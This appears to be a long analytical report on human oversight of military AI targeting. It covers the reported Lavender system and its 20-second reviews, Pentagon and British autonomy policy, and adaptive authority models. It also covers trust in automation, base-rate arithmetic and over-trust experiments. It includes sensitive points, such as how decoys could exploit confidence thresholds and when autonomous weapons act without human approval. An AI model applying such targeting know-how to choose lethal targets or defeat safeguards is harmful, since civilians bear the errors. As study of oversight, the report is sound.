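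Four operators could do the work if none of them paused. The commander could instead limit the software to three proposals a minute, which means ignoring some real targets. He could also raise the score an object needs before the software proposes it, which means missing the doubtful ones. Or he might authorise attacks in advance on targets that are easy to recognise and far from civilians, and save the operator's time for the rest. All of these are better than keeping the approval step and letting it shrink to five seconds, because the commander knows what he has given up.

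Twenty seconds is only an example. It may be enough for a tank in an open field, but it is too short to establish whether a man in a city belongs to an armed group.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli publications, reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises their investigation, which drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war because it linked them to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

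The sources also described an internal assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong. Nobody outside the military has audited this figure. If it was right and applied to the whole list, around 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Two sources alleged that early rules allowed the military to attack a junior member even if it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians as well. An officer applying such a rule would have to consider both whether the name was correct and who else was in the building.

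The Israeli military disputes this account. In June 2024 it publicly described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed in it did not establish that a person was a lawful target. It described another system, Habsora, as a tool that points analysts towards objects possibly connected to armed groups. It said analysts then had to investigate each suggestion independently and get approval from an authorised officer. The military said its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes" and denied that they selected targets for attack by themselves. It presented the technology as a way to improve intelligence and reduce mistakes.

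Both accounts include a person who approves, and they differ more over what officers did in practice than over the formal procedure. In the military's account, Lavender is a fairly modest decision-support system because the analyst starts a fresh investigation. In the officer's account, the machine's list had become the evidence and the approval was a formality. Both accounts could be accurate for different units or weeks. The six officers had direct knowledge but are a small group, while the military knows its own rules but has an interest in defending them.

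Records could settle much of the disagreement. The military's account is the better one if they show that officers rejected a substantial share of Lavender's suggestions and consulted other intelligence before deciding, but not if they show that officers accepted nearly everything within seconds.

A short review is partly a choice about staffing and tempo, not just a result of the number of targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, which is a lot of work, but a large intelligence service could do it over several months. Habsora's reported rate in the May 2021 operation, 100 targets in a day, would leave more than 14 minutes for each target even with only one person on duty at any time.

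A longer review helps only if the officer can see why the system flagged someone. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications and found methods that could link a person to an armed group through social connections, shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone or address. It cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible. People in Gaza changed address because their homes had been destroyed. An officer can discount a score raised by three moves in a month only if the system shows what raised it.

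### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons would not govern a database like Lavender even if an American unit used one, because it covers weapon systems. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. It sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing the target, however simple or advanced the technology is:

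- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Some guided missiles that steer themselves after launch belong here.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets, but people can watch it and stop it.
- An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets after activation. The supervised kind is a subset of this category.

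The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every attack, though people often assume it does. The U.S. government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise human judgment without controlling the weapon manually, by deciding when, where, why and how to use it, taking into account the law of war and the rules of engagement. The 4-by-4-kilometre permission could therefore satisfy the directive.

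Testers must show that an autonomous weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. If its software changes, for example through machine learning, it needs new tests. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and training and doctrine must explain what its autonomy can and can't do.

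Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when military need is urgent, but the Pentagon must then tell Congress. Supervised weapons that protect crewed vehicles and bases from sudden attack are exempt, an exception that would suit a system like Trophy.

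It is not always clear whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous. If an operator marks three tanks on a screen and the missile picks one of them, he has clearly selected a specific group. If he orders a weapon to attack "the tanks in that wood" without having seen any, it is less clear whether he has selected a group or only described one, and the answer affects whether the weapon needs the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap, but thinks the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than replace them.

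On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and ordered a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell in early September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 wording. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

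The Pentagon had already approved a revision of its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed in June. The new text describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and mentions "serious moral and legal dilemmas" without giving guidance on them. These passages are in a chapter on the future, so they don't authorise anyone to give up human approval today, but they treat that approval as a current practice that may change.

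### The British position

British policy, set out in 2022, uses a similarly flexible phrase. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the Ministry of Defence says there must be "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", and that it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop targeting software under its Asgard programme. Their contracts concentrate on the "Decide" part of the ministry's Sense-Decide-Effect cycle, although the ministry describes the products as decision support.

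In May 2026 Al Carns, then the minister for the armed forces, told the *Financial Times* that there should always be a human in the process, but that Britain must be able to remove that person if necessary because its adversaries won't care about having one. EFE's *Reino Unido estudia usar armas autónomas que pueden disparar sin intervención humana* also reports him saying that some British missile systems can already identify and hit their targets with great autonomy. EFE judged it unclear whether his words marked a change of policy, but Carns said they did not contradict existing policy, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports.

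Carns may well be right, because the British promise is narrower than it sounds. In a recent statement to a United Nations body, the government said that it neither had nor intended to develop weapons that operate without appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A missile that chooses its own target inside an area approved by a commander could meet those conditions. If so, Carns was talking about dropping approval for each attack while people continue to grant authority in advance. But he didn't say which circumstances would make this necessary, or who would decide that they had arisen.

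His remarks also no longer represent a serving government. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in October, in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, that a new government had committed even more strongly to its ambitions for military AI, but this doesn't show whether the new government shares his view on removing the human.

### Authority that moves during a mission

The arrangements described so far keep the level of authority the same from launch to landing. In adaptive autonomy, either the operator or software following set rules changes it during the mission.

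The usual argument for rules that shift authority between operator and machine is workload. If more than three proposals are waiting, software could let the easy ones proceed unless the operator vetoes them, then require approval again when the queue is shorter. But queues grow when a lot is happening, and smoke, crowded roads and fleeing civilians also make recognition harder at those times, so the rule would give the machine more authority when it is less reliable.

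Another possible trigger is the machine's confidence. A drone might need approval for any target that it scores below 95% and act alone above that. This works if the score is accurate, meaning that about 95 of every 100 objects scored at 95% really are what the label says. But a good decoy is built to get a high score, so an enemy who learned the rule could get the drone to waste attacks on decoys without a human approving them. Losing the communications link can also shift authority to the machine. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off direct human control.

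Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a model in which authority depends on several conditions at once. The person and the machine learn from each other, and the machine's authority changes at a rate given by

change in authority = k₁ × trust + k₂ × shared awareness − k₃ × uncertainty

Shared awareness means how closely the two agree about the state of the mission, and the k values are weights that somebody chooses. To protect the operator, a separate rule takes authority away from the machine and slows the flow of tasks if his mental workload passes a safety threshold. This is the opposite of handing work to the machine when the operator is busy. It is more cautious, and it makes sense as long as the commander controls the tempo, which he would not do if an enemy attacked with 40 drones.

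Maathuis and Cools tried out the model on a single invented case, a cyberattack that would shut down the air-defence servers of a coastal city for an hour. Planners had to weigh this advantage against harm to civilians, such as the loss of hospital data links. The simulation started with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, and the weights were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. With these numbers, authority begins by rising at a rate of

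(0.45 × 0.40) + (0.35 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.35) = 0.18

In the simulation, authority rose gradually for the first 30 minutes. Trust then collapsed, and authority fell sharply. The attack's advantage outweighed the expected harm for only 44% of the hour, so the model's output was to delay, abort or replan the attack.

With the starting values in this equation, uncertainty alone can't reduce the machine's authority. Even if uncertainty rose to 1, the change in authority would be 0.2675 − 0.25 = 0.0175, which is still above zero. Trust or shared awareness would have to drop first, and a commander would want uncertainty to reduce the machine's authority before that happened.

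The demonstration tested whether the equations produce plausible behaviour. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective because it reproduces expected doctrine, such as withdrawing authority under uncertainty. But they wrote that behaviour into the equations, so seeing it in the output is weak evidence that the model is effective. The demonstration involved no officers or real targeting software, and it didn't compare adaptive authority with a fixed level. It therefore can't show whether people would notice a change of authority in time or make better decisions because of it.

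Under adaptive autonomy, the operator may not know who is in charge. If he believes the drone still needs his approval when it has switched to firing unless he vetoes the strike, he will take his time over a picture while the countdown runs. The safest rule is probably that software may reduce its own authority at any time, but only a person may increase it.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

All the arrangements above assume that people set the task and machines help carry it out. Writers on military technology call this a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature. The term became popular through chess, where for some years a player using a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, applied it to warfare.

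Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) that the opposite arrangement may prevail, with software directing people. They name it after the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Software has become good at many kinds of analysis and planning, while robots still struggle with stairs, mud and door handles, so an efficient army would have software direct people, especially on land. An army that waits for its officers to think may also lose to one that doesn't. And if following the software's directions saves soldiers' lives, a commander will find it hard to justify ignoring them.

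Sparrow and Henschke predict this, but they think it raises serious ethical problems. A soldier might have to risk his life, or kill, because software had calculated that he should.

The premise about bodies is much weaker in the air. Small drones are cheap and fly well, so an air force that trusts software to direct an attack has little reason to use humans to carry it out, and is more likely to end up with autonomous weapons than with minotaurs. Even on land, finding a good route or matching guns to targets is a narrower task than command. A commander also has to guess what the enemy wants, choose between conflicting aims, and cope with situations that are new to the software.

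Another reply is that a machine can't be in command because nobody can hold it accountable. The demand in Trump's memorandum that AI respect the chain of command suggests that the American government agrees, at least on paper. This establishes who may lawfully give an order, but is less reassuring about who actually decides what the order says. A lieutenant's orders could all come from a human captain who reads them off a screen, has no time to consider them and has never changed one.

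According to the officer who described Lavender, something close to this had already happened in an office. Software produced the list, and a person worked through it too fast to use his own judgment. According to the military, the analysts were still centaurs, with software that showed them where to look. An inspector could find out which description fits a given unit by checking how often its officers reject or change the machine's proposals, and what happens to an officer who does so often.

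## How trust decides whether a commander relies on the machine

Two officers can use the same targeting software under the same rules, with the same time for each decision, and one may reject a third of its proposals while the other rejects almost none. Part of the difference comes from how much each trusts the software. Psychologists began studying trust in machines in factories and cockpits long before armies had software that proposes targets, and much of the evidence still comes from those settings.

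### Performance, process and purpose

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See group people's reasons for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it.

A company commander might trust a recognition program because it labelled 50 vehicles correctly this week, because he knows that it detects engine heat and so should work at night, or because its designers meant it to find tanks in open country, which is today's task. Each reason can mislead him. The 50 vehicles may all have been easy to recognize, and the program could miss a tank that has stood still since yesterday because its engine is cold. A program designed for reconnaissance may flag every doubtful shape, since a false report does little harm in scouting, and this makes it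 unsuitable if somebody later connects it to a weapon.

People tolerate a machine's fault more easily when they understand it. Lee and See report experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and in which people kept using a faulty machine if they knew about the fault in advance. A gunner would find it easier to work with a rangefinder that always reads 50 metres too long than with one that is occasionally wrong by 20 metres for no reason he can find.

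New equipment has no track record, so crews' trust in it has to start from something else. In 1996 the psychologists Muir and Moray found that operators of a simulated plant began with faith in the machine and only later judged its dependability and predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See had already doubted that trust passes through fixed stages. They think people use whatever information they have, which on the first day may be only a written description of what the machine is for.

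Hearsay also affects trust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this. A sergeant who tells his platoon that the new drone never misses may shape their trust in it before anyone has flown it.

### Trust in the machine, confidence in oneself

An operator's confidence in his own ability also affects whether he uses the machine. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or with three automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in manual control while Lee introduced faults. Lee and his supervisor, Moray, found that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and tend to take over when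 they don't. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each person's own bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. This is a strong result, but the personal biases explain some of it, and the experiment did not test operators under fire.

The comparison explains how a soldier can switch a machine on and off even when his trust in it stays the same. Suppose a gunner rates his aiming software at 60 out of 100 and his own aim at 75 by day, so he aims by hand. At night he rates his own aim at 40 and uses the software, though his trust in it is still 60. Lee and See cite a similar result with drivers. After a navigation aid made errors, drivers' trust in it and reliance on it fell further in a city they knew than in one they didn't.

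The gunner, however, compares what he believes the two hit rates are. If he hits 70 targets in 100 but believes he hits 90, and correctly believes that the software hits 80, he will aim by hand and hit ten fewer targets in every 100 than the software would. His trust in the software is well calibrated, so the mistake comes from his overconfidence in himself. People made this kind of mistake in another laboratory experiment in the review. The experimenters had modelled the automation on the participants' behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants still had more confidence in themselves.

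### What use and disuse teach

Trust affects how much a person uses a machine, and use affects what they can find out about it. If two platoon leaders receive identical robotic scout vehicles, the slightly more trusting one might send his out, watch it cope with a stream bed and send it further the next day. The other might leave his parked and have no reason to change his mind. After a month they may disagree completely about a machine they judged almost alike at the start. Lee and See think this loop may explain why operators often end up using either full automation or none.

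This is less of a problem with software that only marks targets, because a distrustful crew can search for itself and compare its results with the screen. Automation that carries out an action is harder to judge, because nobody sees how it would have driven or steered unless somebody lets it. This may be one reason why trust in Lee and Moray's controllers never fully recovered after their reliability improved. An army could get round the problem by having the driving software show, while a soldier drives, the route it would have taken.

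Heavy use creates the opposite problem. Lee found that operators checked trusted controllers less often than distrusted ones. Suppose recognition software mislabels one vehicle in 50. An operator who checks every label will see about ten errors among 500 vehicles. If he checks only one label in ten after a good week, he will see about one error among the next 500. The software hasn't improved, but it will seem ten times better unless he remembers how few labels he checked.

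Trust also lags behind events. Lee and Moray found that a fault has its largest effect at once and smaller effects over the following trials, roughly as if trust closed a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each time:

new trust = old trust + k × (level the machine now deserves − old trust)

In an invented example with k = 0.3, a commander's trust in a drone is 80 when jamming reduces the trust it deserves to 40. His trust falls to 68, 59.6 and 53.7 after the next three missions, so for several missions he still relies on the drone more than he should.

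People who first encountered a machine when it was unreliable also trusted and used it less even after it had improved, so if an army hands out half-finished prototypes, its soldiers may trust and use the finished version less. There doesn't seem to be a single level of reliability at which people give up on a machine. Lee and See found estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% in different studies.

### Why 95% accuracy can mean 28%

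A commander who wants his trust to match the machine's performance will probably ask how accurate it is, but even a true answer can mislead him.

Suppose sensors pick up 1,000 contacts, such as vehicles or small aircraft, of which 20 are hostile. The software flags 95% of the hostile contacts and 5% of the others.

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False flags: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- Share of flags that are right: 19 ÷ (19 + 49) = 28%

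The software handled 950 of the 1,000 contacts correctly, so its manufacturer can honestly advertise 95% accuracy. Yet nearly three out of four flags are wrong, because even a small percentage of 980 harmless contacts outnumbers the 20 hostile ones. (A device that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate here.)

The table keeps the software the same and changes only the number of hostile contacts.

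| Hostile contacts in 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Hostile contacts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 49.9 | 4% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% | 1 |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% | 5 |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% | 10 |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 25 |

A crew that trains on a range where half the targets are hostile will learn, correctly, that 19 flags in 20 are right. If it then patrols a district where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile, the same trust is far too high, even though the software is unchanged. The absence of a flag, however, is much less reassuring during a large attack. Only one of the district's 932 unflagged vehicles is hostile, but if 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile, one in 20 unflagged vehicles would be.

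The commander therefore needs the testers to tell him what share of hostile contacts and what share of harmless contacts the software flags, measured in conditions like his own. He also needs an estimate of how many contacts are hostile. No manufacturer can supply that estimate, because it depends on the enemy and the place, and his intelligence staff may be able to give him only a range. If they estimate that 20 to 100 of every 1,000 contacts are hostile, he should expect between 28% and 68% of the flags to be right.

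A 28% chance that a flagged contact is hostile is high enough to justify sending a drone for a closer look, but far too low to justify firing. If a second sensor with the same error rates examined the 68 flagged contacts, it would flag about 18 of the hostile ones and between two and three of the others, so 88% of the contacts flagged by both sensors would be hostile. This holds only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently, and a decoy with a heated engine may fool both.

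### What officers and controllers say they trust

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) examines trust in drones, which had by then been an accepted tool of American policy for about 15 years. Macdonald and Schneider had surveyed joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, the people who direct air strikes from the ground. These controllers and observers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when friendly troops were under fire, according to a later summary by Paul Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

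Defenders of the drone crews objected in two replies in War on the Rocks. The first noted that none of the people Macdonald and Schneider quoted had mentioned any experience with drones, and that nobody could tell how many of those surveyed had ever called in drone support. It also rejected some interviewees' picture of drone pilots as detached gamers. The second cited the battle for Raqqa, in Syria, where a unit commander described endless demand for drones even though other aircraft were available.

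The complaint about inexperience is serious, since trust without experience depends mostly on reputation. Raqqa is weaker evidence than it looks, because the commander's words come from a U.S. Air Force news release and demand for drones shows that troops rely on them, not that they trust them. Troops may ask for a drone because it can stay overhead for hours, even if they would feel safer with a pilot above them.

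CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, accepted the controllers' concern about the narrow view through a drone's camera, which people compare to looking through a drinking straw, but argued that better drones could fix it. If the view was too narrow to tell friend from enemy in a confused fight, the controllers' distrust was well calibrated. People fly these drones remotely, so the survey partly measured trust in distant pilots and provides little evidence about trust in software that chooses targets.

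In October 2023, Lushenko studied trust in software by surveying officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States will draw its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology in a war against a powerful opponent and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including whether the technology was lethal, how closely people supervised it and how often it misidentified targets, so he could work out how much each one changed the ratings.

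The officers trusted the technology more when it gathered intelligence than when it attacked, when humans supervised it, and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also gave weight to civilian deaths, protection of their own troops, mission success and compliance with international law. Telling them that China or Russia was adopting similar weapons did not make up for a lack of oversight. One officer wrote that he wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems without an accountable human, which may be a stricter standard than he realised. The software in the example with 20 hostile contacts already has 95% accuracy. For 95% of its flags to be right, it could make only one false flag for every 19 correct ones, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

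Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing about 800 ratings. Lushenko says the officers were not a representative sample, and the number of ratings doesn't make that sample any larger. In November 2023 he gave the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, the group in his study with Sparrow. The cadets were more trusting than the officers and more willing to accept software that misidentified targets, especially when it contributed a lot to the mission.

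It isn't clear whether this difference will last. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which younger people trusted AI more, and point out that it matters whether the cause is age or generation. If it is generation, the cadets will keep their attitude when they reach high command. If it is age, they will grow more cautious, and older commanders will keep distrusting tools that their lieutenants like. Also, unlike the officers, the cadets have never had to answer for a real strike.

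In the surveys, these people stated how willing they would be to work with a weapon, but they did not use one. Saying they would work with a weapon is not the same as relying on it. Lee and See report an experiment in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, then ignored the automated aids more often. Finding out how people behave when the machine gives wrong advice requires experiments.

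### Measuring an attitude

Questionnaires, records of use, override counts and physical signs such as heart rate often produce different estimates of trust, because factors other than trust also affect each of them.

The rate at which operators override a machine is useful only if somebody establishes afterwards which of its proposals were correct, and after a real attack that can be impossible. Suppose two operators each receive 100 proposed targets, of which 90 are right. One rejects the ten wrong proposals, while the other approves those and rejects ten right ones. Both have an override rate of 10%, though the first made no mistakes and the second made 20.

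Physiological measures have a similar weakness. If a pilot's pulse rises when the software takes over, he may distrust it, or he may have just seen a missile. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) mentions a Pentagon programme, Air Combat Evolution, that is looking for objective measures of pilots' trust in AI during dogfights, where the two explanations are hard to separate. Even two questionnaires designed to measure trust in automation turned out to be only weakly related.

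Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a U.S. Army attempt to measure soldiers' trust in machines better. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. They wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones were based mostly on civilians or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiering. Soldiers compared the machine with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as covering a flank and avoiding friendly fire. The researchers also attached recorders and cameras to soldiers in exercises, and used a simulation to measure how much other soldiers relied on the weapons.

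The questionnaire did not work well. When the researchers looked for groups of questions that soldiers answered in similar ways, they found one about whether the machine followed the plan and functioned, one about danger, and one that compared it with a soldier. A fourth group made no sense, because questions meant to indicate trust counted against it. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust" and blamed some confusing questions. The live firing ended when all three drones had broken.

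A tester should therefore collect several measures of trust and look at where they conflict. Soldiers who report high trust but keep checking the machine's work may be giving the answer they think the Army wants. Those who report low trust but never check may not have time to.

### Handlers and dogs

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a way to build trust that doesn't depend on measuring it. Wood argues that soldiers should think of themselves as handlers of AI systems, much like the handlers of combat assault dogs, rather than as users. The test pilot of uncrewed jets made a similar comparison, but Wood applies it in detail, from a system's design to its repair.

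Wood starts from the fact that nobody can look inside a dog's mind either. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. He concludes that trust comes mainly from familiarity and doesn't require transparency. Explanations from the software can help a handler who already knows it well, but they can also give him false confidence.

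The future handler would start working with the system while engineers were still training it. He would see what data they used and what mistakes it made, and he would try to trick or break it to learn its limits himself. In the field, he would decide whether to let it act on its own, and he would have to stop any attack he judged too dangerous for civilians. He would also be responsible for what the system did. Afterwards, he would work with the technicians on repairs and have a say in any retraining.

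This makes it clearer who is responsible than most "teammate" language does. It also puts a soldier who knows how the machine behaves next to the officer who gives the order. The officer might see that a drone has passed its acceptance test, while the handler remembers that it twice mistook hay bales for vehicles in training.

Wood admits that the comparison has limits. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, but a fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once. Soldiers also get attached to machines. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, even though robots are sent to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests keeping the same software with the handler and moving it between vehicles, so that the handler still has the same partner after a vehicle is lost.

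### Updates, habits and test records

Software updates are a harder problem for the handler model. A dog's behavior changes little from one day to the next, but an army can replace a drone's recognition software overnight without changing how the drone looks or sounds. Suppose the old version made ten errors in 200 trials, all in fog, and the new one makes six, all among trees. The new version is better on average, but a handler who has learned to worry about fog and relax in woodland will now be wrong about both, and more dangerous than a newcomer who worries everywhere.

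Wood would presumably say that handlers should take part in the retraining. This could work for a small unit with a few specialised machines. But when 5,000 drones all receive the same update, most handlers will first encounter the new version in the field.

Familiarity can also lead to over-trust. The operator who cut his checks to one label in ten did so because the software had worked well for him, and a handler with a year of good missions has even more reason to stop checking. Wood wants handlers to have reliable gut feelings, but those depend on cues. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its sound and colour, and who felt uneasy when a computer separated him from both. A dog gives its handler similar cues with its ears and posture. A recognition program that mistakes a bus for a launcher draws the same box as when it is right, unless its engineers have found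 a way to display its uncertainty.

Personal experience is also a small sample. If a drone has completed 100 missions without a wrong identification, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% per mission, because a drone with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 missions without an error. After 1,000 faultless trials, the same limit falls to about 0.3%. A test team can run that many trials, which is more missions than any handler can run between updates.

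Trust can rest on test records instead. A useful record would list the software version and, for each kind of terrain and weather, the number of trials, hostile objects missed and harmless objects flagged. A new commander can read it on his first day, and testers can repeat the trials after every update. Balis and O'Neill think rigorous testing may be enough to justify using some advanced systems even if nobody can follow the systems' reasoning, but they add that testing methods will have to change. Wood also accepts that an opaque system can earn trust by passing many varied tests.

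Test records have gaps too. Balis and O'Neill point out that armed forces have little data from real operations because they encounter their enemies only occasionally, while a civilian system can learn from everyday use. An enemy will also look for whatever the testers left out. A handler who knows the machine may notice odd behavior before it shows up in the statistics, and can often tell when the terrain is very different from the test range.

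For a weapon, though, test results should determine where and against what the commander may use the machine. The handler should be free to hold it back within those limits, but he should not exceed them just because it has always worked for him. After an update, permission to use the machine should be suspended until testers have repeated the trials and the handler has had time to work with the new version.

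## What experiments show about over-trust and distrust in identifying targets

Suppose a drone operator thinks the people in a building are civilians, but the software labels them as fighters. He has to decide whether to accept the label without knowing if it is right. In air defence, both trusting a system that is wrong and distrusting one that is right have led to deaths. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after the system misidentified them, and in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner despite correct information from their own system.

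Experiments that gave people simplified target-identification tasks with advice from a machine have produced very different results, partly because the researchers counted different things. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people reversed most of their identifications when a robot disagreed with them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, found that American officer cadets followed wrong advice from an AI in about one trial in 25.

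### A drone mission with a random adviser

In their first experiment, Holbrook and colleagues had 135 undergraduates direct a simulated armed drone over 12 destinations. Each destination was one trial:

1. Eight grey aerial pictures of buildings flashed up for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four a tilde (~), which meant civilians.
2. One of the pictures came back without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried.
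3. The student rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
4. A human-shaped robot gave its own opinion.
5. The student answered again, with a new confidence rating.
6. The robot commented on this answer, and the student chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot's software couldn't process the pictures, and it disagreed with the student in half the trials, whatever the right answer was. The students didn't know this, although the robot had warned them that it could make mistakes. Nobody told them after a trial whether they had been right. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Students couldn't avoid harm by always withdrawing, because any enemies left alive in the simulation would kill civilians.

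The students kept their answer in 98.8% of cases when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and 61.9% of their decisions about the missile went against what they had first thought. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time, which is close to chance. This drop affected only half the trials, and accuracy hardly changed in the other half, so it fell to about 63% over the whole mission.

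In the second experiment, 423 American adults did the same task online. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 67.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues also tested whether a humanlike machine is more persuasive. In the first experiment, a robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projected one. In the second, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications for a talking humanoid, 68.9% for a talking box with cameras, and 65.1% for the same box when it showed its verdicts as text. The experiments didn't vary whether the machine was called a "teammate", but humanlike features added less than four percentage points, so the label probably isn't the main cause of over-trust.

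### Were they wrong to give way?

The participants had a reason for changing their minds, since in the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who were surer of their first answer were also more likely to keep it. Anyone who believes an adviser is more accurate than they are should switch when the two disagree, so the participants weren't careless. Their over-trust lay in believing that the robot was better at the task when its advice was random.

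Students would also have found it hard to notice that the advice was random. A student who was right 72% of the time would have expected a robot that was right 90% of the time to disagree in about four of the 12 trials. The robot disagreed in six, and few people who didn't know the right answers would conclude from two extra disagreements that it was useless.

The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer to machines more than to colleagues. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their simple task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and was not particularly stressful, and they call for tests with soldiers and police.

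The researchers suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. But their participants had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot gave its advice. An army therefore shouldn't expect to prevent over-trust merely by making operators record a first judgment.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn compared AI with human advisers. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then completed ten test rounds. The first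 five were easier, and in the last five one distinguishing feature was completely hidden. The time limit was 10 or 7 seconds.

In most rounds, participants received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst after their first answer. They read that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description.

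Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. A well-tested human swayed them more than a well-tested AI. When the adviser was still in training, the AI swayed them more, which suggests that people expect more from an AI at that stage than from a person.

Participants' likelihood of switching their answer on AI advice also varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

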